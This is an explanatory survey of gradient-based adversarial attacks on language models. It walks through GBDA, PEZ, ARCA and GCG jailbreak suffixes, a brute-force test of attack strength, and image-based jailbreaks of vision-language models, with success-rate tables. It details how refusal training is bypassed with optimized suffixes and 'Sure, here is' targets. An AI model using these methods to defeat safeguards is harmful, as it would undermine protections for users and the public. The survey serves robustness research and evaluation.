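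### GBDA: a score for every token at every position

In *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (2018), Yang, Chen and colleagues had already trained a network to propose word replacements that fool text classifiers. The gradient-based distributional attack (GBDA) of Guo and colleagues instead optimizes a separate probability distribution for each text it attacks, so it needs no such network.

For a text of n tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, GBDA keeps a matrix Θ with n rows and V columns. Row i holds a score for every token that could stand at position i. The softmax function turns the row into probabilities πᵢ by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. Drawing one token from each row gives an actual text z, and the attacker wants the drawn texts to fool the classifier on average:

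min over Θ of E_{z∼P_Θ} [ ℓ(z, y) ]

Here P_Θ is the distribution from which texts are drawn, y is the correct label, and ℓ is a loss that falls as the attack gets closer to success. Guo and colleagues compute ℓ by taking the classifier's score for the correct label, subtracting its highest score for a wrong label, adding a margin, and setting any negative result to zero.

This objective has no usable gradient, because a small change in a score usually leaves the drawn token as it was and occasionally replaces it outright. GBDA therefore gives the model a weighted mixture of embeddings in place of a drawn token:

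e(πᵢ) = Σⱼ (πᵢ)ⱼ · e(j)

If πᵢ is a one-hot vector, the mixture is the ordinary embedding of one token. Otherwise it is a point between token embeddings, and the loss varies smoothly as the weights change. Replacing the choice of a single token with a mixture is called a relaxation.

### Gumbel-softmax and its temperature

GBDA doesn't use the probabilities πᵢ directly as the weights. It adds random noise to the scores and divides by a temperature T before applying the softmax:

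(π̃ᵢ)ⱼ = exp((Θᵢⱼ + gᵢⱼ)/T) / Σᵥ exp((Θᵢᵥ + gᵢᵥ)/T)

Each gᵢⱼ is an independent draw of Gumbel noise, computed as −log(−log u) from a uniform random number u between 0 and 1. With this noise added, the token with the highest score is an exact random draw from πᵢ, and the softmax gives a smooth version of that draw. Since the noise does not depend on Θ, the gradient can pass through the formula to the scores.

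The temperature T sets how closely the mixture resembles one token. Suppose the noisy scores for three tokens are 2, 1 and 0. The last column below gives the derivative of the first token's weight with respect to its own score, π̃(1 − π̃)/T.

| Temperature | Weights of the three tokens | Response of the first weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37, 0.33, 0.30 | 0.023 |
| 1 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.22 |
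| 0.1 | 0.99995, 0.00005, almost 0 | 0.00045 |

At T = 0.1 the model receives something very close to a real token, but almost no gradient reaches the scores. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports the same problem for a plain softmax near a one-hot vector. A common compromise is to start at a high temperature and lower it gradually. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026), which uses Gumbel-softmax for a task unrelated to attacks, found that lowering the temperature too fast made results much worse.

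### The gap between a mixture and its tokens

In the toy model, tokens A, B and C have embeddings 0, 0.5 and 2, and the loss is (e − 0.6)². A mixture of 70% A and 30% C has embedding 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, so its loss is zero, lower than any real token's. Rounding to the most probable token gives A, the token the attacker started with, which has a loss of 0.36. Drawing a token at random from the mixture gives A 70% of the time and C 30% of the time, for an average loss of 0.84. Neither method can give B, which has the lowest loss of the three tokens, 0.01.

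A mixture of 14 parts B to 1 part C also has embedding 0.6 and zero loss, but it rounds to B, the best token. The relaxed loss is the same for both mixtures, so minimizing it doesn't favor the one that rounds to B.

Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, call the loss of performance on rounding the "projection gap". Gumbel noise at a low temperature works against it. The model then receives almost pure A on some draws and almost pure C on others, so the 70/30 mixture has an average loss near 0.84 instead of zero, and moving probability to B reduces it. At a high temperature each draw is itself a blend, and the attacker can again profit from embeddings that belong to no token. (Geisler and colleagues later narrowed the gap with a projection that limits the entropy of each mixture, meaning how widely it spreads its weight.)

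### Penalties, starting point and sampling

GBDA attacks classifiers, so the altered text should still mean what the original meant. Guo and colleagues add two penalties to the loss:

L(Θ) = E[ ℓ(e(π̃), y) ] + λ_lm · NLL(π̃) + λ_sim · ρ(x, π̃)

- NLL, the fluency penalty, is the negative log-probability that a language model gives the altered text. It is high for text with high perplexity. For a mixture, it averages over the possible tokens by weight.
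- ρ, the similarity penalty, is 1 minus a similarity score called BERTScore. A language model computes an embedding for each token in its context. BERTScore matches each token of the original x with the most similar token of the altered text, and gives rarer tokens more weight.

The constants λ_lm and λ_sim set the strength of the penalties. The penalties serve the same purpose as a limit on pixel changes in images, but they discourage large changes rather than forbid them. In one news item, GBDA with the fluency penalty replaced "European Commission" with "eurozone Union". Without the penalty, it produced fragments such as "Thecom Commission".

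The search also starts at the original text. Guo and colleagues set the score of each original token to 12 or 15 and all other scores to 0. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the softmax gives each original token a probability of about 76% or 98%. GBDA then takes 100 gradient steps, averaging over ten draws of the noise at each step.

At the end, GBDA draws token sequences from P_Θ and tests them on the classifier, stopping at the first success or after 100 draws. Guo and colleagues do this because a low relaxed loss does not guarantee that any particular draw will work. Even if only 5% of draws fool the classifier, the chance that at least one of 100 does is over 99%. They also convert every draw to text and retokenize it before counting it, which changed about 2% of tokens and rarely made an attack fail.

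### What GBDA did to classifiers

Guo and colleagues attacked 1,000 test texts per task. The table gives the accuracy of two classifiers, one built on GPT-2 and one on BERT, before and after the attack.

| Task | GPT-2 | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| AG News (news topics) | 94.8% → 6.6% | 95.1% → 2.5% |
| DBPedia (article topics) | 99.2% → 5.2% | 99.2% → 7.1% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 97.8% → 2.9% | 97.3% → 4.7% |
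| IMDB (film reviews) | 93.8% → 7.6% | 93.0% → 3.0% |

The strongest earlier attack in the comparison, which replaces words without using gradients, reduced BERT's accuracy on AG News to 10.6%. GBDA took about 20 seconds per text. Distributions optimized on GPT-2 also transferred to BERT. Texts drawn from them cut its accuracy on AG News to 8.8%, after an average of 107 queries that returned only a label.

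An automatic similarity measure rated most altered texts close to the originals, but some of the successful attacks shown in the paper are doubtful. In one, the classifier's task was to label whether a sentence about pesticide limits contradicts another. GBDA changed "no assigned value" to "varying assigned value", and the classifier no longer labeled the pair a contradiction. A careful reader might well agree with the new label, since the contradiction depended on the word "no". The reported figures therefore probably overstate the number of real errors somewhat.

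Guo and colleagues acknowledge that GBDA can replace tokens but not insert or delete them, and that its matrix has n × V entries even though most successful attacks change only a few tokens.

### PEZ: a continuous copy that is never reset

In *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023) wanted to find prompts automatically, mainly for image generators. Gradient descent easily finds a good soft prompt, which is a sequence of optimized embedding vectors that need not match any tokens. But a soft prompt cannot be typed into a text box, and rounding its vectors to tokens after optimization tends to ruin it.

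The tokens nearest to a soft prompt can have almost nothing to do with what the prompt does. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) shows this by training soft prompts to solve a classification task while lying close to the tokens of an unrelated, preselected text. On four of five tasks, the nearest tokens matched the preselected text to within about one word, while accuracy fell by less than 2% in relative terms.

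Rounding after every step has the opposite fault, because projection cancels short steps, as it did in the previous section's toy model. PEZ avoids this by keeping two versions of the prompt, P and P′:

1. Start with a continuous prompt P, made of the embeddings of randomly chosen tokens.
2. Find the nearest real token to each vector in P, and call the result P′.
3. Compute the gradient g of the loss at P′.
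4. Apply it to the continuous prompt: P ← P − γg, where γ is the step size.
5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end round P to its nearest tokens.

Wen and colleagues took the idea from methods for training neural networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1. Rounding a weight after each update would undo any small change to it. These methods therefore keep a real-valued copy of each weight, compute the gradient with the rounded weights, and apply it to the copies. Small updates in the same direction add up until a copy crosses zero and its rounded weight changes sign.

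In the toy model with step size 0.1, each step from A adds 0.12 to the copy, which rounds to B once it passes 0.25.

| Step | PEZ: continuous copy | PEZ: nearest token | Projection after every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | A | A |
| 2 | 0.24 | A | A |
| 3 | 0.36 | B | A |

PEZ reaches B on the third step but does not stay there. B's embedding is slightly below the ideal 0.6, so the gradient at B is −0.2 and the copy keeps rising by 0.02 per step. On step 48 it reaches 1.26, past the halfway point between B and C, and the nearest token becomes C, the worst one. The large gradient at C moves the copy back to 0.98, which rounds to B, and from then on PEZ lands on C once every 15 steps. An attacker who stops on one of those steps gets C, so it is safer to keep the best real tokens found along the way.

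The cycle occurs because PEZ computes the gradient at the rounded prompt but applies it to the continuous copy, which can drift a long way before the rounded prompt changes. PEZ does always measure the loss on real tokens, so any low loss it finds belongs to a real prompt, unlike the low loss of the 70/30 mixture.

### What PEZ gained

Wen and colleagues used PEZ to search for eight tokens that described a given picture well according to CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. They then generated a new picture from those tokens with Stable Diffusion and used a different CLIP model to measure its similarity to the original. On a sample from LAION, a large collection of web images, PEZ scored 0.697. A specialized tool that builds captions of about 77 tokens scored 0.707, but only 0.539 when limited to eight tokens. Wen and colleagues also used PEZ to find a prompt that avoided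 a banned word but still made a commercial image generator reproduce a picture the ban was meant to block.

How much of this is due to the continuous copy? Ordinary projection after every step scored 0.689 on the same images, nearly as much. The results were similar when Wen and colleagues searched for ten-token prompts that help GPT-2 Large classify text:

| Task | Projection after every step | PEZ | Soft prompt |
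|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 87.56% | 88.05% | 93.35% |
| AG News | 74.36% | 76.94% | 92.76% |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 87.75% | 87.78% | 94.65% |

Plain projection performed this well with step sizes between 1 and 10, whereas PEZ used 0.1 to 0.5. That fits the toy model, where projection escapes from A if the steps are long enough. The copy seems to help mainly by reducing the need to tune the step size. The last column shows how much performance drops when the prompt must consist of real tokens. On AG News the drop is almost 16 percentage points, and PEZ recovers little of it.

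### Why success on classifiers did not carry over

GBDA had almost eliminated the accuracy of several classifiers, and PEZ had found useful prompts, but Zou and colleagues could not get either method to make two chat models produce chosen harmful strings. Refusal training is a likely cause, but it cannot be the only one, because GBDA also does badly on a model without it.

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tried to make the original GPT-2, which has no refusal training, output a chosen toxic text of one to three tokens. The attacker could change up to 30 tokens of the conversation. GBDA succeeded in 12% of cases when those tokens came before the user's question and in 16% when they came after it. ARCA, a coordinate search related to AutoPrompt, succeeded in 67% and 84%, so most cases had a solution that GBDA usually failed to find.

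The number of acceptable outputs is a likely reason. An attack on AG News succeeds if any of three wrong labels beats the right one. A target of two tokens is one of about 2.5 billion possible pairs in GPT-2's vocabulary, and a sentence such as "Sure, here is a poem about rain" is far more specific. *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023), which introduced ARCA, describes this difference between its task and ordinary attacks on classifiers. The GPT-2 result supports this explanation but does not rule out others, because the classifier experiments also used different starting texts and rounding methods.

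The distance between the attacker's tokens and the model's answer is another possible explanation, and Carlini and colleagues tested it. A classifier has no target text, whereas a chatbot's answer comes after tokens that the attacker does not control, such as the markers that open the model's turn. On GPT-2, moving the attacker's tokens closer to the answer changed GBDA's score by about the margin of error. On LLaMA, a larger model, the same change raised GBDA's success rate from 1% to 10% and ARCA's from 2% to 61%. Distance therefore hurt both attacks on LLaMA, but GBDA did poorly there even when the tokens were close.

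The starting text may also matter, but this is conjecture because none of these experiments varies it while holding everything else fixed. An attack on a news classifier starts with a real news item and changes a few words, so most positions stay close to one-hot vectors and rounding hardly affects them. In a 20-token suffix, every position can change, and each can end up as a mixture of tokens that rounding changes a lot.

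Poor tuning could also explain part of the failure. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports on a competition to find inputs that make a model with 1.4 billion parameters output given strings. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how closely the output matched, PEZ scored 0.052 and GBDA 0.056. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the suffix attack that succeeded on chat models, scored 0.068 in its standard form but 0.987 in the winning team's tuned version. A low score for an untuned method is therefore weak evidence against the idea behind it.

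*Claudini* (2026) compares 33 optimizers with equal computing budgets on forcing five models to output ten random tokens, a task the models had no reason to refuse. GBDA's average loss was 11.01 and PEZ's was 11.21, against 4.43 for GCG. But two relaxations from 2024, Geisler and colleagues' PGD and ADC, reached 4.44 and 4.47. An optimizer that AI agents developed from ADC reached 1.85, tied for the best in the study. Other methods that optimize continuous stand-ins therefore did about as well as GCG or better, which places the problem in how GBDA and PEZ handle the relaxation.

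Cakar and colleagues built Soft-GCG, a continuous version of GCG that mixes tokens with Gumbel-softmax, as GBDA does. It lowers the temperature during the search, typically from 2.0 to 0.1, and takes the highest-scoring token at each position at the end. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, they report success rates at least equal to GCG's, in 2.5 minutes instead of 81. However, they counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. By that standard, 39% of harmful requests in a related test succeeded with no suffix, and GCG's 76% in the same test fell to zero under two stricter automatic judges. Soft-GCG also scored 100% on the smallest Gemma 3 model, whose answers had become incoherent, and 0% on the 12-billion-parameter version. Soft-GCG is faster than GCG, but counting missing refusal phrases can't establish that lowering the temperature closed the gap between the continuous mixtures and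 the final tokens.

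## The 2023 brute-force test: were the models robust or the attacks weak?

By the middle of 2023, automatic text attacks worked well on classifiers but not on chatbots with refusal training. Either the training had made the chatbots robust, or adversarial inputs existed and the searches were too weak to find them. A failed search could result from either, so in June 2023 Carlini and colleagues designed a test to distinguish between these explanations. Their strongest text attack was ARCA, which they used instead of HotFlip and the trigger search because it generalizes and outperforms both.

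### How ARCA scores candidate tokens

Jones and colleagues built ARCA (autoregressive randomized coordinate ascent) to look for a model's failures before its release. It can optimize a prompt x and an output o together, for example to find a French prompt that GPT-2 continues in English, with neither text chosen in advance. It maximizes

φ(x, o) + λ · log p(o | x)

Here φ measures how well the pair shows the target behavior, the second term rewards outputs that the model is likely to produce, and λ sets the balance between them. Like AutoPrompt, ARCA works on one position at a time, shortlisting 32 tokens and then evaluating each one exactly.

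The usual gradient estimate breaks down when the position lies in the output. The gradient at an output token shows how that token would affect the ones after it, but not how likely the model is to produce the token in the first place. Nothing follows the last token, so there the gradient of log p is zero. ARCA therefore splits the score of a candidate v for output position i into two terms:

- The linear term is φ plus λ · log p(later output tokens | x, earlier output tokens, v). ARCA estimates it from gradients.
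- The language-model term is λ · log p(earlier output tokens, v | x). A single forward pass gives its exact value for every candidate at once.

ARCA also changes the linear estimate. HotFlip uses the gradient at the current token, whereas ARCA averages the gradients at randomly chosen tokens substituted into that position. Jones and colleagues conjecture that the average approximates the loss better for tokens far from the current one.

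The toy model supports them. Its gradients are −1.2 at A, −0.2 at B and 2.8 at C, which average about 0.47. Multiplying this average by each embedding gives 0 for A, 0.23 for B and 0.93 for C. Lower is better, so C now ranks last, although HotFlip's estimate ranked it first. A still ranks ahead of B, so ARCA needs a shortlist of two and an exact check to find B.

A jailbreaker usually fixes the target output in advance and changes only the prompt. The language-model term then doesn't affect the ranking, so ARCA is essentially AutoPrompt with averaged gradients. Averaging still helped a lot. When Jones and colleagues searched for prompts that made GPT-2 produce given three-token toxic outputs, ARCA succeeded 58% of the time, compared with 29% for AutoPrompt and 4% for GBDA.

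Those figures count only outputs that at least one method reached in at least one run. Jones and colleagues made this adjustment because some outputs may be unreachable from any prompt, and missing those isn't a failure of the search. But the adjustment also excludes any reachable outputs that every method missed.

### Thirty tokens against Vicuna

Vicuna is a chatbot made by further training LLaMA, including training against toxic output. Carlini and colleagues attacked it the same way they had attacked GPT-2, with 30 tokens and a short toxic phrase as the target. They placed the tokens in harmless conversations between a person and an assistant, and counted an attack as successful if the phrase appeared anywhere in the reply.

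| Position of the 30 tokens | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| Before the user's question | 6% ± 2% | 0% ± 1% |
| After the user's question | 8% ± 2% | 1% ± 1% |

Even these rates slightly overstate the attacks' success, because in a few cases Vicuna produced the phrase and then retracted it, once by adding that it was only kidding.

Vicuna's training against toxic output doesn't fully explain why ARCA did poorly. It may explain the results with the tokens after the question, where ARCA reached 61% on LLaMA, which had no such training, and 8% on Vicuna. But with the tokens before the question, ARCA reached only 2% on LLaMA, less than on Vicuna, so something other than that training must have been stopping the attack in that position.

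One obstacle is the text between the attacker's tokens and the answer. The model's input has the form

P_pre ‖ X ‖ P_post

where ‖ means "followed by", X is the attacker's text, and the attacker can't change the other two parts. P_post always includes the marker that opens the model's turn. Jones and colleagues had let ARCA write right up to the answer, where it could exploit common word sequences. After "Barack", for instance, a language model will almost always write "Obama". After the marker, the model is starting a fresh reply, and the attacker's tokens have to influence it from further back.

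*What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) proves a theorem that suggests why this is hard. It concerns a single self-attention layer, the part of a transformer that passes information between positions. The theorem uses the part of the layer's output for the fixed text alone that is at right angles to the output the attacker wants. If that part is longer than k·γ at any fixed position, no k attacker tokens can produce the wanted output. The number γ depends on the layer's weights, the fixed text and the maximum length of the embeddings. The longer the right-angled part is relative to γ, the more tokens the attacker needs. A full model has many layers and other components, so the theorem doesn't give the number of tokens Vicuna would require.

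Fixed text doesn't always stop an attack, though. Carlini and colleagues point out that ARCA had succeeded less than 40% of the time on GPT-2 even when it controlled every token before the answer, and they expected the marker to lower that rate. Yet in their own experiments ARCA succeeded on GPT-2 in most cases, probably because they allowed 30 tokens, while the earlier prompts had at most eight.

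### Testing an attack on a problem with a known answer

The same ambiguity had already arisen with image classifiers, where many published defenses looked robust only because their designers had tested them with weak attacks. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposed first testing the attack on a network with adversarial examples planted in it. To build this network, they replace a defended network's last layer with one trained to distinguish versions of an image well within the permitted distance from the original from a few versions exactly at the limit. If the new layer separates the two groups perfectly, each image at the limit is a guaranteed adversarial example. An attack that finds none on this network is too weak to show that the original network is robust.

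The original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defenses failed this test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defenses, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the remaining two. They compare a failed test to an error in one line of a mathematical proof. The theorem may still be true, but the proof gives no reason to believe it.

Planting adversarial examples requires altering the network. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, instead searched exhaustively without altering it. An image has too many dimensions to search in full, so they searched a grid in a slice of one to six dimensions and ran PGD in the same slice. On an undefended network, PGD with 20 restarts found an adversarial example for every image that any method had shown to be vulnerable. On a defended network, it found them for 91%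 of such images, compared with 63% for a single PGD run and 95% for the grid search. The defense had made adversarial examples harder to find using gradients but had not removed them.

Text suits this approach because an attacker chooses from a finite list. Carlini and colleagues built their test on GPT-2 as follows:

1. Take many short passages from Wikipedia.
2. Put different token sequences of a fixed length in front of each passage, and record what GPT-2 outputs next. Try every sequence if possible, or a million random ones if there are too many.
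3. Keep the passages for which the output is nearly always the same but occasionally differs. After "Barack" it is almost always "Obama", but if the text in front is "The first name [", GPT-2 may close the bracket instead.
4. Make the rarest output the target. The team set its frequency at about one in a million.
5. Give the attack the passage, the target and the same number of free tokens in front. It passes if it finds any sequence that produces the target, whether or not brute force found the same one.

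The targets are ordinary tokens and GPT-2 has no refusal training, so neither robustness nor refusal can explain an attack's failure. There are also many solutions to find. If one sequence in a million works, there are about 2,500 solutions with two free tokens. With ten free tokens and the same frequency, there would be around 10⁴¹.

### What ARCA and GBDA missed

Carlini and colleagues averaged the results over eight sets of problems, with 2 to 20 free tokens. They then made the task easier by giving the attacks up to ten times as many tokens as brute force had needed.

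| Tokens allowed | Brute force | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number | 100% | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| 2 times as many | 100% | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| 5 times as many | 100% | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| 10 times as many | 100% | 30.6% | 9.5% |

Brute force scored 100% because the test problems were built from solutions it had already found. ARCA failed on nearly nine out of ten problems. Even with 100 tokens for a problem that ten can solve, ARCA would be expected to fail more than half the time.

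The comparison favors brute force by giving it more computing time. Brute force could try a million sequences per passage, while ARCA, with the settings that Jones and colleagues used, would test at most about 16,000 for a ten-token problem (50 rounds, ten positions, 32 candidates each). That many random guesses would hit a one-in-a-million target only 1.6% of the time, so ARCA's gradients probably help, and a longer run might have scored higher. But at an 11.1% pass rate, a failed ARCA run clearly isn't good evidence that no solution exists.

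ARCA's 8% success rate on Vicuna establishes little, because we don't know what share of the reachable toxic phrases it found. If ARCA found 11.1% of them, as it did in the brute-force test, about 72% of the toxic phrases were reachable. If it found 84%, its success rate for toxic phrases on GPT-2, only about 10% were. These experiments don't show which estimate is closer, because the test used GPT-2 and deliberately rare outputs. Carlini and colleagues chose GPT-2 because brute force on larger models would have taken too much computation, and argued that attacks which fail on an easy model are unlikely to do better on a harder one. They recommend that any attack pass their test before it is used to judge a model's robustness.

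### The same attack through a picture

Vision-language models accept pictures as well as text. They run the picture through an image encoder and usually convert the result into vectors of the same kind as token embeddings, which the language model processes alongside the embeddings of the user's text. A picture therefore gives the attacker something close to a soft prompt, and every step from the pixels to the probability of the answer is differentiable.

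Carlini and colleagues could therefore use ordinary PGD. They started from an image of random noise and adjusted it to raise the probability that the reply would begin with a toxic phrase. For phrases of several tokens, they summed the losses for each token, computing each loss as if the model had already produced the earlier tokens. The attack took at most 500 steps, and the limit ε was too large to constrain the changes to the image. The phrases and conversations came from the same collections as in the text experiments.

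| Model | Attack success rate | Mean distance from the starting picture |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Adapter | 100% | 3.91 |
| Mini GPT-4 (Instruct) | 100% | 2.51 |
| Mini GPT-4 (RLHF) | 100% | 2.71 |
| LLaVA | 100% | 0.86 |

The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The team reports it only to show how little change was needed, since an attacker who starts from noise has no original picture to preserve. They call LLaVA ten times more vulnerable than the other models, although its distance in the table differs from theirs by a factor of three to five.

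Mini GPT-4 offers the most useful comparison with the text attacks because it connects an image encoder to Vicuna without changing Vicuna's weights. The text attacks had almost always failed against Vicuna, while PGD on an image always succeeded against Mini GPT-4. Whatever Vicuna had learned about avoiding toxic output did not stop an attacker who could choose continuous inputs.

### From continuous inputs to tokens

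Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack could make a refusal-trained model produce harmful output. Their reasons were that continuous image inputs already did so and that existing text attacks missed solutions known to exist. Both are true, but they don't prove the conjecture. The image results show that harmful continuous inputs exist, and the brute-force test shows that a failed search is poor evidence that no harmful token sequence exists. A model could be vulnerable to images and still have no harmful token sequences, and weak attacks would fail on it just as they failed on Vicuna.

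For example, suppose the toy model misbehaves only when the loss is below 0.001, which requires an embedding within about 0.03 of 0.6. Gradient descent on the embedding gets there easily, but no token does, since even the best token, B, has a loss of 0.01. A real attacker can combine 20 or 30 tokens in an enormous number of ways, which makes it much more plausible that some combination works but doesn't prove that one does.

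There is now a proof that vulnerability to continuous inputs is very general. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, show that a standard GPT-style transformer can produce any sequence of output vectors, given the right sequence of input vectors. Each of its layers computes x + f(LN(x)), where LN is a normalization step that keeps the input to f within a bounded size. The values of f are therefore bounded too, say by M. To produce an output y, the attacker needs an x that satisfies

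x = y − f(LN(x))

The right-hand side has length at most M + ‖y‖, so it maps a large enough ball into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map of a ball into itself leaves at least one point where it is, and that point is the x the attacker needs. Repeating the argument layer by layer covers the whole transformer.

The proof works regardless of how developers trained the model, which weakens the first of the two reasons for the conjecture. If practically every transformer has harmful continuous inputs, finding them in Vicuna is little evidence that Vicuna also has harmful token sequences. The picture attack does add to the theorem, because it controlled only part of the input and PGD found its solutions in at most 500 steps.

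Jiang and Haghtalab state that their result does not directly apply to prompts made of tokens. Even with continuous inputs, it doesn't extend to two steps of generation. If the model's first output vector becomes its next input, the second output can differ from the first only by a bounded amount, so no initial input can produce a pair of outputs that are further apart.

Experiments with real tokens give more direct evidence. Bhargava and colleagues put up to ten optimized tokens in front of Wikipedia passages and tried to make a chosen token the most likely next token. On Falcon-7b, an open model with 7 billion parameters, they succeeded for 97.16% of the tokens that actually came next in the text. They succeeded for 46.43% of targets drawn evenly from across the model's likelihood ranking of its whole vocabulary. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely with four or fewer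 added tokens.

These are lower bounds because, as the brute-force test shows, a failed search doesn't prove that a target is unreachable. They suggest that short token prompts can strongly influence a model's output, but producing one unlikely token is much easier than getting a chatbot to answer a request it would refuse. Only finding a token sequence that worked could settle the conjecture, and in July 2023 Zou and colleagues found sequences that made Vicuna comply with 99 of 100 harmful requests.

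## Greedy coordinate gradient: the suffix attack of July 2023

Zou and colleagues called their search greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG. Two members of the team, Carlini and Nasr, had also worked on the brute-force test a month earlier. Most of GCG came from earlier work. The gradient shortlist comes from HotFlip and AutoPrompt, and people who wrote jailbreaks by hand had already learned to ask for answers beginning with "Sure". The team credits GCG's success to combining a target sentence, a search that covers every position of the suffix at once, and optimization on many requests and several models together.

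### The target sentence

Zou and colleagues decided against trying to raise the probability of a complete harmful answer written in advance, for two reasons. First, a request has many acceptable answers, and some may be far more probable than the one the attacker wrote. Second, an answer to one request doesn't help the attacker find a suffix that works for others.

They target only the opening of the answer, a sentence that agrees and repeats the request, such as "Sure, here is a poem about rain" in the harmless example from the first section. If x₁…xₙ are the tokens of the whole input, including the suffix, and x\*ₙ₊₁…x\*ₙ₊H are the H tokens of the target, the loss is

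L(x₁…xₙ) = −log p(x\*ₙ₊₁…x\*ₙ₊H | x₁…xₙ)

The attacker can change only the suffix tokens. Repeating the request in the target matters because a suffix like "forget the poem and tell a joke" would also make "Sure" a likely first word.

The attack relies on the model continuing as it began, which it usually but not always does. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, treat replies that agree and then refuse as a separate category.

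The loss gives every target token the same weight, but they are not equally hard to obtain. Suppose the rain target has eight tokens. The model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.001, and gives each later token a probability of 0.9 once the earlier ones are in place. "Sure" then contributes 6.9 to the loss, and the other seven tokens together contribute 0.74. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models*, tracked the loss of individual target tokens during GCG runs and concluded that the first token is the main difficulty. They then split the search in two, first looking for a suffix that produces an opening word such as "Sure" and then for one that produces the whole sentence. With 500 steps in total, the same as for ordinary GCG, success on Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 19.5% to 39.0%. (They used test requests from HarmBench,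 a standard collection of harmful requests with its own classifier for judging answers.)

### The search

GCG looks for the suffix as follows, with the settings that Zou and colleagues used:

1. Start with a 20-token filler suffix, such as a row of exclamation marks.
2. Run one forward and one backward pass to get the gradient with respect to the one-hot vector at each suffix position.
3. At every position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the most negative gradient entries, which are the best swaps by the first-order estimate.
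4. Create 512 trial suffixes. Each is a copy of the current suffix with one swap, at a random position, to a random token from that position's shortlist.
5. Measure the exact loss of all 512 and keep the trial suffix with the lowest.
6. Repeat from step 2, for 500 steps.

As written, GCG makes the best of its 512 trial swaps without checking whether it improves on the current suffix, so the loss can rise from one step to the next. This is a reason to keep the suffix with the lowest loss in the whole run instead of the last one.

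The shortlists contain 20 × 256 = 5,120 swaps per step, and GCG tests about a tenth of them, or 256,000 over 500 steps. Testing all 640,000 possible swaps at every step would take 320 million evaluations, 1,250 times as many.

AutoPrompt differs in one respect. It picks a position first and then tests candidates only there, whereas GCG lets swaps at all positions compete. To see why this could matter, give the toy model a second position, so that the loss is (e₁ − 0.6)² + (e₂ − 2)². The suffix starts as B, A, which has a loss of 0.01 + 4 = 4.01. With a shortlist of two tokens per position, and testing all four candidates, GCG sees the following:

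| Position | New token | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B (no change) | 4.01 |
| 1 | C | 5.96 |
| 2 | B | 2.26 |
| 2 | C | 0.01 |

GCG puts C in the second position in one step. AutoPrompt does the same if it picks the second position, but if it picks the first, where the token is already the best available, it wastes the step. In a 20-token suffix, there may be many positions where no single swap would help at a given step.

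The comparison's settings also put AutoPrompt at a smaller disadvantage. AutoPrompt tests swaps at only one position per step, and that position has only 256 shortlisted tokens, so a batch of 512 must contain repeats. If AutoPrompt drew its batch at random as GCG does, it would test about 221 different swaps per step on average, compared with about 487 for GCG. Some of GCG's advantage may therefore come from testing more different candidates.

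### One suffix for many requests and several models

To find a universal suffix, Zou and colleagues add up the gradients and the losses over several requests, each with its own target sentence. Before summing, they clip each gradient to length 1 so that no single request dominates the shortlist. They found that it works better to add requests one at a time. The search might start with a request for a poem about rain, add one for a poem about snow once the suffix works on the first, and add a third only once it works on both.

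The same addition works across models that share a vocabulary, such as the versions of Vicuna with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Each gradient has one entry per vocabulary token, and entry 4,001 refers to the same token in both models, so the entries can be summed. Gradients with respect to embeddings can't be combined this way, because each model has learned its own embeddings and the vectors may have different numbers of dimensions.

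This difference also explains why an attack made of tokens can transfer. A finished suffix is text, so it can be given to any chatbot, even one that splits it into different tokens. A soft prompt has meaning only for the model it came from, and nobody can type it into a chatbot.

### AdvBench and the results on open models

Zou and colleagues built a test set called AdvBench, with 500 harmful strings and 500 harmful requests. For the strings, which average 16 tokens, the attack must make the model output the exact text. For the requests, any answer that makes a reasonable attempt at the task counts as a success. The team wrote 100 strings and 50 requests by hand and had a Vicuna model without refusal training produce more from those examples. The resulting set is repetitive. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) point out in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* that 25 of the requests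 contain the word "bomb", and they used a more varied subset of 50.

The table gives attack success rates. The first two columns of figures are for suffixes optimized on a single string or request, and the last two are for one suffix optimized on 25 requests and then tested on 100 others.

| Model | Method | Exact string | Single request | 25 training requests | 100 new requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
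| Vicuna-7B | GBDA | 0% | 4% | 4% | 6% |
| | PEZ | 0% | 11% | 4% | 3% |
| | AutoPrompt | 25% | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| | GCG | 88% | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GBDA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | PEZ | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| | AutoPrompt | 3% | 45% | 36% | 35% |
| | GCG | 57% | 56% | 88% | 84% |

Eliciting exact strings is the cleanest test of the search because nobody has to judge the output. GCG beats AutoPrompt by a very large margin on this test. On requests to Vicuna, the two methods perform almost equally, so AutoPrompt with a good target sentence would have been enough to break that model. Searching all positions helps when the target is hard to reach.

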